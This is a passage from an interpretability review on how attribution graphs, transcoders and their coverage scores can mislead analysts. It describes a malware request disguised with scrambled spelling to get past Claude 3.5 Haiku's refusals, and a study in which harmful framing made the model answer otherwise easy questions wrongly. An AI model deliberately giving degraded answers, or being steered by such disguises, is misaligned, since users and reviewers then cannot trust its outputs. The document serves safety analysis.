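The nested design had the highest replacement and completeness scores at every conversation length, followed by the per-token design and then the turn-averaged one. The designs rank differently by reconstruction error. On single tokens, the nested autoencoder's error was 0.167, slightly worse than the per-token autoencoder's 0.162. The turn-averaged autoencoder reconstructed turn averages with an error of 0.097, the lowest of the three designs, yet it had the lowest graph scores. Its error on single tokens was 1.799, worse than always predicting zero.

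Researchers nevertheless train transcoders to reduce reconstruction error, because the replacement score is hard to optimise. *CLT-Forge* reports that training directly for the score gave unstable, noisy results.

### Which comparisons are safe

Comparisons are safest when they change only the substitute and keep the original model, prompts and software the same, as Ameisen and colleagues did when they compared cross-layer and per-layer transcoders. Most other comparisons change several things at once.

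The errors of 11.5% and 21.7% don't establish that a larger model is harder to represent, though it may well be, because the researchers also trained the transcoders differently. They trained the 18-layer model's transcoder only on the kind of text used for pretraining, and the Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder on a mixture that included fine-tuning data. They also kept the sparsity penalty constant across transcoder sizes for the 18-layer model but raised it with size for Haiku, because otherwise larger Haiku transcoders would have had more active features.

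Graph scores depend on where errors can enter. Der and colleagues placed autoencoders at only four depths, so errors can enter their graphs at only those depths, rather than at every MLP layer as in a standard graph. Their scores also rose with the length of the conversation. They suggest that longer conversations may spread the computation over more features, or that the input tokens may account for a smaller share of influence, but they did not test either explanation. A higher score on a longer prompt is therefore not yet good evidence of a better explanation.

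Software settings also affect the scores. Hanna and colleagues document that the *circuit-tracer* package includes at most 7,500 features in a graph by default. At 235 active features per token, the average for the Haiku transcoder, a prompt would reach that limit after about 32 tokens. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues treat features they have not yet traced as errors when deciding which to trace next. Pruning a graph also lowers its scores, because the removed nodes count as errors.

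Two papers use the name "completeness" for different measures. For Mazur and colleagues, a graph is complete if the contributions that remain after removing the small ones still add up to the target feature's pre-activation. That sum includes contributions from error nodes, so a graph could be perfectly complete in this sense even if every contribution came from errors. Its completeness score as Ameisen and colleagues define it would then be close to zero.

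### Why no score is the percentage of behaviour explained

A replacement score of 0.61 does not mean that the graph explains 61% of the model's behaviour, even for a single prompt.

Taking absolute values hides cancellation. If a feature receives +6 from some features, −5 from others and +1 from an error node, its pre-activation is 2. The absolute values add up to 12, so the error node's share is about 8%, even though it supplies half of the pre-activation. The opposite can also happen. If features contribute +2 and two error nodes contribute +3 and −3, errors make up 75% of the absolute input and none of the net input. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative to taking absolute values. In the first example, this would raise the error node's share to about 14%, which is still far from half.

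For the same reason, equally strong paths add the same amount to the replacement score whether they raise or lower the score of "basketball". The replacement score therefore measures a share of the total influence in both directions, not how much of the model's reason for choosing "basketball" the graph captures.

Both graph scores measure influence inside the local replacement model, so a high score is also not evidence that the original model takes the same steps. Olah's toy transcoder memorised one list and reconstructed its layer's output on that list, but attributed the output to the wrong inputs. Its reconstruction error on the list was almost zero, so a graph of it would score close to 1.

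A graph can have a replacement score above zero without explaining anything about the MLP layers. Even if a transcoder had no features, tokens could still reach the output directly through the frozen attention layers, and the score would count that influence as accounted for. A score of 0.6 is impressive if the same prompt would score 0.1 without any features, and much less so if it would score 0.5. Reporting the score without features as a baseline would make the replacement score easier to interpret.

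Both scores also count any feature as part of the explanation, whether or not anyone understands it. For example, the feature in the Michael Jordan group that responds more strongly to "synergy" counts in full. Ameisen and colleagues regard the gap between their labels and what features truly represent as another major source of error, but neither score includes it.

Finally, averages can hide the prompts on which the method fails. If 234 of 260 prompts had a replacement score of 0.66 and the other 26 had a score of 0.1, the average would still be 0.60. When Der and colleagues trained autoencoders only on the assistant's turns, the error at the deepest of their four layers was 0.088 on assistant turns and 0.272 on user turns. Testing only on assistant turns would not have revealed how poorly these autoencoders represented the user's messages. Training on both types of turn reduced the error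 on user turns to 0.101.

Unusual prompts are often the important ones for safety work. Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's refusal of a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal features got their input. This did not surprise them, since the transcoder had seen little text like it. They use the graph scores partly to flag prompts that their method handles badly, which requires looking at the scores one prompt at a time. But each prompt's score is an average over its nodes, so a long, ordinary message could score well overall even if the errors were concentrated on the one scrambled phrase that mattered.

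## What the graph leaves out: errors, attention patterns and inactive features

An attribution graph can leave out the step that decided an output in at least three ways. The transcoder may fail to reconstruct the step, which then ends up in an error node. The step may lie in an attention pattern, which the graph treats as fixed. Or the output may have depended on a feature staying off, and by default the graph includes only features that were on. An analyst can tell from an error node that something is missing, but the graph doesn't show when it has left out the explanation for an attention pattern or the effect of an inactive feature.

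### Whether reconstruction errors are noise

If reconstruction errors were random noise, analysts could mostly ignore error nodes, because the errors would contain none of the model's mechanisms. Most tests of whether the errors are random have used sparse autoencoders that reconstruct the residual stream, rather than transcoders.

An experiment on GPT-2 small in early 2024 seemed to show that an autoencoder's errors change the model's output more than random errors of the same size. The experiment replaced the true residual stream, one layer at a time, with either the autoencoder's reconstruction or a random vector equally far from the true one, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. Across two million tokens, the reconstructions changed the probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did, as measured by KL divergence, which quantifies how far one probability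 distribution is from another.

The random vectors were a poor comparison, however, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random direction mostly misses the ones that matter to the model. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment with a better baseline, moving each activation the same distance along the difference between two other activations. Compared with this baseline, the autoencoder's errors no longer looked unusually disruptive on average, though the result varied considerably between layers. The errors are still not harmless, since they change the output about as much as the baseline steps do.

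In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) asked whether the errors could be predicted from the activations. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 activations from open Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, then tested them on 97,000 others. Depending on the autoencoder, the regressions explained 70 to 95% of the variance in the size of the error and 15 to 72% of the variance in the error vector. If the errors were noise unrelated to the activations, these figures would have been near zero.

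An autoencoder's error can be predictable without containing missing concepts. If an autoencoder made every feature 10% too weak, for example, its error would be easy to predict but would contain nothing new. Engels and colleagues checked for this kind of shrinkage and found that it didn't explain most of their result. They suspect that the linearly predictable part of the error contains many features the autoencoder hasn't learned, and that the rest contains fewer. Compared with new autoencoders trained on the predictable part, those trained on the rest reconstructed their target less well and found features that were harder to interpret. Both parts still worsened the model's predictions in proportion to their size, so the less interpretable part also matters. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the regressions find structure in the errors but don't identify any interpretable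 feature.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) kept autoencoder errors as nodes in its circuits, where they accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance in activations. Participants in AI Safety Camp, a research programme, later examined what such errors do in a single circuit in the post *What is the functional role of SAE errors*. They studied how Gemma-2 2B chooses a verb after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb has to agree with "girls". They scored the model's preference for the correct verb on a scale from 0, for a model with every node set to its average value, to 1, for the intact model.

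When the participants set the error nodes at the last token to their average values in all but the last two layers, the score fell to 0.13. Restoring the 25 most important features in layers 18 and 19 to their original values brought it back up to between 0.75 and 0.85. This suggests that the model needed information in the errors to compute those features. The participants suspect that the errors hold intermediate steps of a computation spread over several layers, but the errors may also hold ordinary features that the autoencoders missed.

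A reader commenting on the post suggested a less interesting explanation, that averaging the errors may simply disrupt later layers by giving them an input unlike any they normally receive. But when the participants replaced the errors with those from a prompt that needed the other verb form, the model's score for that form rose, as it would if the errors carried information about grammatical number.

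The figure of 0.13 doesn't apply to attribution graphs, whose error nodes contain errors in MLP outputs. In the same circuit, removing the MLP and attention errors did much less damage than removing the residual-stream errors. It is also unclear how similar transcoder errors are to autoencoder errors in content. Mazur and colleagues found that transcoders in an image generator made errors that were similar in size to those of autoencoders of the same design, or slightly smaller, but they compared only size.

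### Why larger dictionaries may not be enough

The obvious remedy is to train a transcoder or autoencoder with more features. For autoencoders at one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of the variance as

$$0.186 + 2.708\,d^{-0.317}$$

where $d$ is the number of features. By this formula, going from 16,000 features to a million would reduce the unexplained share from 31% to 22%, and no number of features would bring it below 18.6%. That floor is an extrapolation beyond the sizes anyone measured, and another method might not have it. Engels and colleagues also tried recalculating the feature activities for each input, which barely reduced the part of the error that was not linearly predictable. Using the outputs of autoencoders at earlier layers reduced it more.

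Newer transcoder designs have brought modest gains. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets a transcoder divide a fixed budget of active features unevenly between layers. Compared with giving each layer its own fixed budget, this raised the average replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008 over 100 prompts.

Larger autoencoders also had their largest errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that inputs unlike a model's training data need more autoencoder features to describe them and often have larger reconstruction errors. This is a problem for safety work, where the prompts of interest are often unusual.

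Ameisen and colleagues traced one such input, a disguised malware request for an Office macro that searches for passwords. Refusal features were active at the start of the assistant's turn, but error nodes on the request's scrambled words hid what had activated those features.

The model may have refused because it worked out what the scrambled words meant and recognised a request for malware, or because it took the scrambling itself as a sign that someone was trying to get around its safeguards. In the second case, it might also refuse harmless scrambled text, and might comply with a harmful request disguised in ordinary prose. The graph is compatible with both explanations, so a reviewer could not use it to predict how the model would respond to a request disguised in a different way.

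### How frozen attention hides the deciding step

The graph for another prompt is easy to trace but explains very little. The prompt was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from features on the earlier word "Sally" to features for saying "Sally" and to the output. It shows that the model copied the name, but not why it copied that word rather than "visiting" or "sad".

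Researchers knew a likely answer from much smaller models. Attention heads called induction heads find the word that followed the current word the last time it appeared. Here the current word is "Aunt", and "Sally" followed it before. The match between the two occurrences of "Aunt" is made in the attention pattern, which the local replacement model stores rather than computes. If an analyst removed all information about "Aunt" from the first sentence in that model, its attention to "Sally" would not change. The graph would therefore miss the match even if it had no error nodes.

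An expert could fill this gap by guesswork because induction is well understood, but that is harder for a multiple-choice question. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph attributed the answer "B" mainly to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer, which is the only interesting part of the task, and the researchers describe graphs of this kind as "essentially useless". By looking further, they found three features that seemed to be active on correct answers, and interventions showed that these features played a crucial role.

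### Explaining where attention goes

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added an account of attention patterns to the graphs. An attention head decides how much one position, the query, takes from another, the key. It first computes a score from the residual streams at the two positions:

$$\text{score} = \mathbf{x}_q^{T}\, W_{QK}\, \mathbf{x}_k$$

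Here $\mathbf{x}_q$ and $\mathbf{x}_k$ are the residual streams at the query and the key, and $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. A sparse autoencoder can describe each residual stream as a sum of active features, a constant bias and an error. Multiplying out the two sums gives

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i^q\, a_j^k\; \mathbf{v}_i^{T}\, W_{QK}\, \mathbf{v}_j \;+\; \text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

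where $a_i^q$ and $a_j^k$ are feature activities at the two positions and $\mathbf{v}_i$ and $\mathbf{v}_j$ are the features' directions. Each term in the sum belongs to a pair of features and shows how much that pair raised or lowered the score. With 100 features active at each position, a single head has 10,000 pairs for a single query and key, so researchers list the pairs by size and study the largest.

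An analyst also needs to know which attention heads produced each edge. This is difficult in a transcoder graph because the number of chains of heads an edge can run through grows exponentially with the distance between the layers it connects. Kamath and colleagues therefore replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. With this change, however, effects that pass through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the traced prompt. The team had also tried replacing attention layers or their outputs with features, but errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

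On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads attended partly to names in general and partly to names of aunts or uncles. Other heads had earlier copied information from "Aunt" to "Sally", which marked "Sally" as a word that follows "Aunt". To test this, the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature on "Sally", but only where it affected the attention scores of the selected heads. The model stopped copying "Sally" and instead produced names that are common for aunts.

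For the World War II question, the selected heads tended to attend to options with "correct answer" features, especially when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers tested this by suppressing those features on option B and adding them to A or C. However, they could not fully explain how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes, which represent reconstruction error, obscured the inputs from other tokens.

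The method also revealed an unexpected mechanism. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Some attention heads attended to "banana" when the colour in the question matched, and others when it didn't. The researchers had expected the model to recall the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. For both questions, the graph had strong edges from rather generic features on "banana", and the clearest difference was in which heads carried them. A graph that added up the heads would hide that difference. Strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature at these heads' inputs was enough to change "Yes" to "No".

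These explanations are still incomplete. A position's score alone does not determine how much attention it receives, because that also depends on the scores of the other positions. An analyst may also need to know why a head did not attend to another position, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the inhibitory effects responsible.

Another group has tried replacing the attention layers as well. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced Lorsa, which replaces an attention layer with thousands of simple heads, only a few of which are active at a time. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University combined Lorsa with transcoders, and users can now draw graphs for the open model Qwen3-1.7B that include both kinds of node.

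### Wrong answers under harmful framing

A study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) illustrates why attention matters for safety. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement to each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance.

The model usually still represented which option was correct, since its "correct answer" feature was more active on that option than on the incorrect one in 93% of cases. But the heads that normally select the correct option no longer attended to it reliably. This also ruled out the possibility that the heads were still selecting it and a later layer was reversing the result.

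The researchers examined pairs of features and traced the interference to a feature they call "refuse-and-redirect". In ordinary text, this feature is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Its interaction at the query with "harm detection" features at the key lowered the attention score. For a typical answer-selecting head, the interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. The refuse-and-redirect feature had almost no direct interaction with the "correct answer" features.

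Suppressing the refuse-and-redirect feature raised accuracy from 48.1% to 93%. The researchers got the same result when they suppressed it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads, which is good evidence that the feature works through attention. A standard attribution graph would take the disturbed attention pattern as given, so it could show the model copying the letter of the wrong option, but not that a response to harm had drawn attention away from the right one.

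The explanation does not fit every test. If harm detection on the correct option lowers attention to it, suppressing harm detection there should restore the right answer, but it did not do so consistently. Making the incorrect option seem more harmful did raise accuracy to 81%. Anthropic suggests that the model may assess harm over many layers, and notes that reconstruction errors also interact with the refuse-and-redirect feature in ways the researchers have not worked out. It calls the work preliminary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* adds that the study did not broadly test what else the intervention changed, so the 93% result shows that the feature matters on these questions but does not establish that it can be suppressed without side effects.

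### Features that matter because they are off

Even with attention explained, a graph may leave out a feature that determined the output by staying off. Lindsey and colleagues found such a case when they studied why models make up facts. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and answerable questions suppress "can't answer" features. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are off.

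Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1. The form of the question contributes +3 to its pre-activation, and features for a familiar name contribute −4. The total of −1 is below the threshold, so the feature's activity and outgoing edges are zero, and the graph omits it. With an unfamiliar name, the −4 would be missing and the feature would be active at 3, which might lead the model to say it doesn't know.

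An analyst who suspects a particular inactive feature can add it to the graph and see what suppressed it. Choosing which feature to add is hard because tens of millions are inactive on any prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about "Michael Batkin", a name unfamiliar to the model, and looked for features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. The "can't answer" features were active for Batkin, which made them candidates for features that had been suppressed for Jordan.

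The same approach could help a reviewer whose model has complied with a harmful request. The graph for that request would show what led to the answer but omit any refusal features that stayed inactive. The reviewer could find those features using a similar request that the model refused, then add them to the first graph to see what had suppressed them.

Contrasting prompts works only if the analyst picks a suitable contrast. Comparing the Jordan and Batkin prompts would not reveal a feature that is inactive in both but would be active if the question were in French. As a less selective method, Ameisen and colleagues suggest suppressing active features one at a time to see which inactive ones become active. They also warn that studying connections across all prompts would not automatically solve the problem. Researchers often discard connections between features that are never active together,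 because many of them are spurious, but this also discards connections through which one feature always suppresses another.

### What the coverage scores register

The replacement and completeness scores fall when influence comes from error nodes, but not when a graph leaves an attention pattern unexplained, because an edge through frozen attention counts as fully accounted for. An inactive feature has no influence in the graph, so its absence doesn't lower the scores either. If the "Aunt Sally" graph were a single edge from the token "Sally" to the output, it would score 1 on both.

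*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) provides a measured example. The researchers trained GPT-2 further so that its attention heads used fewer connections between positions, then compared it with the ordinary version on ten pruned graphs. To account for 90% of the attention effects behind the graphs' edges, an analyst needed 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the retrained model. Yet the transcoders for both versions had replacement scores above 80%. (Retraining also changes the model, so the simpler explanation applies to the new version and not necessarily to the original.)

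The scores are an imperfect guide even to reconstruction errors. Among the four transcoder designs in *Cross-Layer TopK*, the one with the largest reconstruction error had the second-highest replacement score. The paper attributes this to the design having more active features, and therefore more paths that avoid error nodes. A transcoder with no reconstruction error would score 1 on every prompt, but its graphs still wouldn't explain why the model attended to "Sally" or what kept the "can't answer" features off.

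## Pruning, grouping and labelling: the analyst's choices

A raw graph can have millions of edges, even for a short prompt. Analysts turn it into a published diagram by pruning it, grouping the remaining features into supernodes and labelling them. Each step discards some of what the transcoder did capture, so a diagram can omit a mechanism that the raw graph contains.

### Pruning

Ameisen and colleagues prune in two stages. The first stage ranks nodes by their influence on the output along all paths and keeps the highest-ranked nodes until they account for about 80% of the summed influence of all nodes. The second stage recalculates influence in the smaller graph and scores every remaining edge. An edge's score is its share of the target node's input, multiplied by the target's influence. If a basketball feature takes 0.6 of its input from a Michael Jordan feature and has an influence of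 0.5, the edge scores 0.3. The second stage keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for about 98% of the total score.

Pruning with these defaults typically removes about 90% of a graph's nodes and 99.8% of its edges. The researchers call the thresholds arbitrary. They chose them by hand to preserve important paths while keeping the graph small enough to interpret.

The 80% is also not 80% of what reaches the output. A path through five features adds to the influence of all five, so long paths count several times in the sum. The completeness score, in which pruned nodes count as errors, gives a better idea of the cost. Ameisen and colleagues published four versions of the graph for an acronym prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which continues with "SG":

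| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 0.95 to the default raises the unexplained share from 0.13 to 0.30 with the same transcoder. More than half of the apparent error in the default graph therefore comes from pruning, but a reader who saw only the figure of 0.70 might attribute all of it to the transcoder. The loss of completeness per node removed also grows as the graph shrinks. It is about ten times as large between 0.8 and 0.7 as between 0.95 and 0.9, though nothing in the table makes 0.8 the right place to stop.

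Because pruning ranks nodes one at a time, it can also remove a mechanism made up of many weak features that matter together. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, pruned much harder than the default, with a threshold of 0.4 that left 40 to 80 features. They used 100 prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", where one would expect a model to identify Texas before answering Austin. On one prompt, the pruned graph had no feature for the intermediate state or country. The model may have answered without that step, or pruning may have removed it. An analyst would have to check the unpruned graph to find out.

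### Why analysts group features

In another acronym example, the 18-layer model continues "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalization. For this prompt, all that matters is that the word starts with D, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Drawing them as one box simplifies the diagram and loses little information.

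Grouping is harder to avoid when no single feature matches the concept an analyst has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a "say 'during'" feature that was active on all twelve, but each feature they found was active on only some of them. Features also tended to be more specific in larger transcoders, which is known as feature splitting. Adding features to reduce reconstruction error therefore gives analysts more grouping to do. In a related problem, feature absorption, specific features take over some of the cases a general feature would cover, which can produce a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles.

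An analyst can still group whichever of these features are active on a prompt into a supernode called "say 'during'". But a supernode with the same name in another prompt's diagram may contain different features. Someone comparing the two diagrams might conclude that one mechanism operates on both prompts, even if the supernodes share little except the name. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that manual grouping probably loses information and makes it difficult to study how well mechanisms generalise.

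### How they choose the groups

The researchers had no fixed rule for forming supernodes. Depending on which property mattered for their claim, they grouped features that were active in similar contexts, had similar effects on the output or had similar edges. They generally wanted the members of a group to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. They also tried clustering features automatically, by decoder vectors or by the graph's edges, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed.

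Grouping features by hand lets an analyst show a real mechanism that a clustering program would miss. But the analyst chooses the groups partly to fit a claim, and then uses them to illustrate that claim. For example, an analyst who expects the model to represent Texas will look for features that could go in a group labelled "Texas".

The arrows between boxes involve a further simplification. Ameisen and colleagues calculate the edge from a source group $S$ to a target group $T$ as a weighted average:

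$$E_{S \to T} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} f_t \sum_{s \in S} A_{ts}}{\sum_{t \in T} f_t}$$

$A_{ts}$ is the share of feature $t$'s input that comes from feature $s$, and $f_t$ is the fraction of $t$'s input that comes from outside its own group. Suppose the target group has two features with equal weights. An edge of 0.4 could mean that each feature gets 0.4 of its input from the source group, or that one gets 0.8 and the other none.

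In the second case, the diagram may show a path that does not exist. Suppose the source group feeds only the first feature, only the second feature feeds the output, and no edge connects the two features. The diagram would show arrows from the source to the group and from the group to the output, but no influence would travel along that route. Requiring the members of a group to promote one another helps prevent this, but a reader can't tell from the diagram whether they do.

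Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour their final diagrams account for. The diagrams often omit features that are necessary but "boring", such as those that recognise a maths problem, so a low score would be hard to interpret. The researchers also left readers to judge whether the supernodes were sensible. These choices are reasonable for illustrating one mechanism but riskier for a safety review, because a feature that recognises a test question might look like boring background and still be the reason the model refused.

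### Labels and the lesson of addition

Analysts usually label a feature by reading passages that activate it and looking at the output tokens it promotes. Arithmetic is a rare case where they can check the label. Ameisen and colleagues examined features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so they knew exactly when each feature was active on this task.

The researchers found that they had made numerous mistakes when labelling features from passages alone. For example, they thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, because of the text that followed it in the passages. It was actually active when the model added a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Both labels fit 36 + 59, but someone using the wrong label would wrongly expect the feature to be active for 37 + 58 as well, since that also makes 95. The researchers also had trouble telling apart features for approximate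 size at different scales, and sometimes could not tell whether a feature responded only to certain numbers or whether those numbers were simply common in the data.

Nobody can list every request that a model might refuse, so nobody can completely check labels such as "refusal" and "harmful request" in this way. Separate features for violent vocabulary, a hostile tone and dangerous intentions could all be active on much the same passages. Ameisen and colleagues expect labelling to be much worse for refusal features, which may come in dozens of gradations. They also suspect that a label such as "harmful request" lumps together features with different roles at different depths in the model.

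An experiment on medical advice suggests that labels for safety-related groups can mislead. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a prompt that sometimes leads Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model, to recommend taking five leftover pills at once. Their software grouped the model's MLP neurons rather than transcoder features, and language models wrote the labels. The researchers then switched off one group at a time and counted harmful replies.

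Normally 28% of replies were harmful. Switching off a group of neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, as the label would suggest. But switching off "medication safety deflection" reduced it to 0%, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" raised it to 56%. The last two labels may correctly describe what activates the neurons, but a reviewer who used them to predict the effect of switching off each group would have predicted the wrong direction both times. The paper gives another group two different labels, "urgent medication reminders" and "medical pronouns", and suggests that its actual role is general instruction-following.

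### Automatic grouping

Annotating a graph by hand can take an hour or two, so several teams have tried to automate it. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group features by how they respond to a few related prompts. For the Dallas prompt, the related prompts include "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". Their software records where each feature is most active and applies fixed rules:

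- A feature that peaks on the same word in at least 80% of the prompts, and on no other, becomes a detector for that word.
- A feature from layer 7 or later that peaks mainly on function words, such as "is" or "the", becomes a "say X" feature, where X is a nearby content word.
- Features that are active diffusely across a prompt represent relationships, and most of the others represent broader concepts.

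Features with the same role and name form a supernode. The additional prompts can change a label. Judging from the Dallas prompt alone, one feature seemed to respond to "is", but on another prompt it was most active on the "the" just before "capital", and the software named it "Say (capital)". Every assignment follows from a stated threshold, so another researcher can check it.

The rules still include choices that the data do not determine. When Birardi and Paulo moved each of the main thresholds by 10%, at most 1.5% of features changed role. But when they looked for natural clusters in the same measurements, three methods gave 8, 10 and 13 clusters, not four. Arora and colleagues also chose the number of groups by hand, using 64 for questions about state capitals and 20 for the medical prompts. Silhouette scores run from −1 to 1 and are close to 1 when groups are well separated. On the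 capitals questions, their preferred method scored 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64, so many neurons would have fitted almost as well in a neighbouring group.

To test their supernodes, Birardi and Paulo ran 44,596 interventions on Gemma-2 2B. They suppressed the features for one answer, strengthened those for another and checked whether the model switched answers. Across 2,450 pairs of US states, it switched to the intended capital in 72.8% of cases. The rate was 0.7% when they used random features, matched for number and layer, and 4.2% when they used the features with the most influence in the graph. The success rate of the supernode interventions varied by subject, from 77.8% for book authors to 18.9% for painters.

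In the 72.8% figure, a pair is a success if any of seven combinations of supernodes worked at any of several strengths. With all the supernodes at one default strength, the figure was 31.4%. The control based on influence was tested at several strengths but with only one combination, so having fewer attempts may explain some of its lower success rate. The gap is still large enough to suggest that the groups reflect something about what the features do.

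Patel and colleagues use a simpler method. A language model, GPT-5 mini, describes each feature from five passages and the tokens it promotes or suppresses, then sorts the descriptions into supernodes. This costs about five cents for a small graph. The team compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated for the *circuit-tracer* library, using two tests:

| Test for a language model, given a supernode's description | Human groups | Automatic groups | Random groups |
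|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the one feature description in ten that belongs to the group | 66.6% | 93.4% | 22.1% |
| Pick the five passages in ten that activate the group's features | 81.8% | 83.2% | 54.7% |

The software's large advantage in the first test is less impressive because it formed its groups by comparing feature descriptions, and the test measures whether those descriptions match. People also considered other evidence, which the test does not cover. The second test uses the passages themselves, and the two kinds of group score about the same on it. Neither test measures whether the members of a group act together in the graph, and the software does not use the graph's edges or the features' layers and positions.

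The software found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 of the 100 questions about capitals. In two of the other three, the pruned graph had a suitable feature but the software did not group it. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the structure that other researchers had found.

The instructions that Patel and colleagues gave the language model contain preferences that a human analyst might never state. They told it not to create groups for grammar, capitalisation or the format of the prompt, and to drop groups with no clear connection to the prompt's reasoning or the predicted answer. These rules are a sensible way to make a diagram about Dallas readable. But if a model refused the scrambled malware request because of its strange capitals, and the transcoder had a feature for them, the rules would keep that feature out of the diagram.

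### Two diagrams of one graph

The Dallas prompt shows how far two reasonable diagrams can differ. Birardi and Paulo compared their automatic version with one that a person had made on Neuronpedia:

| | Human diagram | Automatic diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Features | about 21 | 458 |
| Supernodes | 5 | 8 |
| Completeness | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Replacement score | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| States for which the answer could be switched to Austin | 38 of 49 | 40 of 49 |

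For the last row, the researchers asked about a city in another state and used each diagram's supernodes to push the model towards "Austin". The human supernodes did almost as well as the automatic ones, with an average of 4 features strengthened at a time instead of about 97. When the researchers shuffled the labels on the human diagram's features, the switch to "Austin" never worked, so it matters which features are grouped together. But two very different sets of supernodes passed the test about equally well, so the test gives little reason to prefer one to the other.

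The graph scores can't settle the matter either. The automatic diagram scores higher largely because it includes many more features. The scores depend only on which features a diagram includes, not on how the analyst groups them. One analyst might put every feature related to Texas in a single box, while another might separate features that represent the state from "Say (Texas)" features, which promote the word "Texas" and so compete with the correct answer. The two diagrams could have identical scores but give different explanations of how the model arrived at "Austin".

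### Records that make the choices checkable

A reviewer can't reconstruct these decisions from a finished diagram, but recording them takes the analyst little extra work. For pruning, the record should include both thresholds and the scores before pruning, after pruning and for the features in the final diagram. The reviewer can then separate what the transcoder didn't capture from what the analyst removed, and check whether the main paths remain at a different threshold.

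To check the grouping, the reviewer needs a list of each supernode's members, by feature number and token position, and a list of the most influential features left out. With these, they can check whether an arrow between two supernodes holds for most of the members, whether any omitted feature would change the explanation, and whether supernodes with the same name in different graphs contain the same features.

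Birardi and Paulo made a related check on their own groups. When a feature appeared in the graphs for two different US states, their software put it in the same supernode 76.6% of the time and in an unrelated one 7.3% of the time. For books, the figures were 47.5% and 39.7%, though the researchers think that trouble with matching literary names explains part of the inconsistency. (In the remaining cases the supernode changed in a way that made sense, for example from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)".)

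Labels need testing on examples that the analyst did not use to write them. The most useful examples are those on which rival labels imply different activity. For the addition feature, 37 + 58 would have been enough. For a feature labelled "harmful request", a reviewer could try a dangerous request in polite, ordinary prose, a harmless request with scrambled capitals, and a history question full of violent words. If the feature is active on the harmless request and the history question but not on the dangerous request, the label is wrong, even if it fits the original passages.

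## Testing the graph by intervening in the original model

Even a carefully labelled diagram describes the local replacement model, so what it implies about the original model is a hypothesis. To test it, researchers change a feature's contribution while the original model runs, then check whether later features and the output change as the graph implies. The original model runs its own MLP layers, including whatever the transcoder missed, so the result can contradict the graph. With the *circuit-tracer* library of Hanna and colleagues, users can run such tests on open models by setting features to any value and observing the output.

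### Constrained and iterative patching

The original model has no transcoder features to switch off. Analysts instead change its MLP outputs by the amount the feature writes to them. To multiply the activity $a_s$ of a feature $s$ by a factor $M$, the software changes the MLP output at layer $\ell$ from $\mathbf{y}^{\ell}$ to

$$\mathbf{y}^{\ell} + (M-1)\,a_s\,W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$$

A factor of 0 removes the feature's contribution and a factor of −1 reverses it.

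Cross-layer features complicate these interventions because each one writes to many layers. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3. In the original model, layer 3 may produce its share only in response to layer 2's output. If an analyst subtracts the feature at layer 2, layer 3's output may already change, so subtracting the feature there too would count the same effect twice.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a procedure they call constrained patching:

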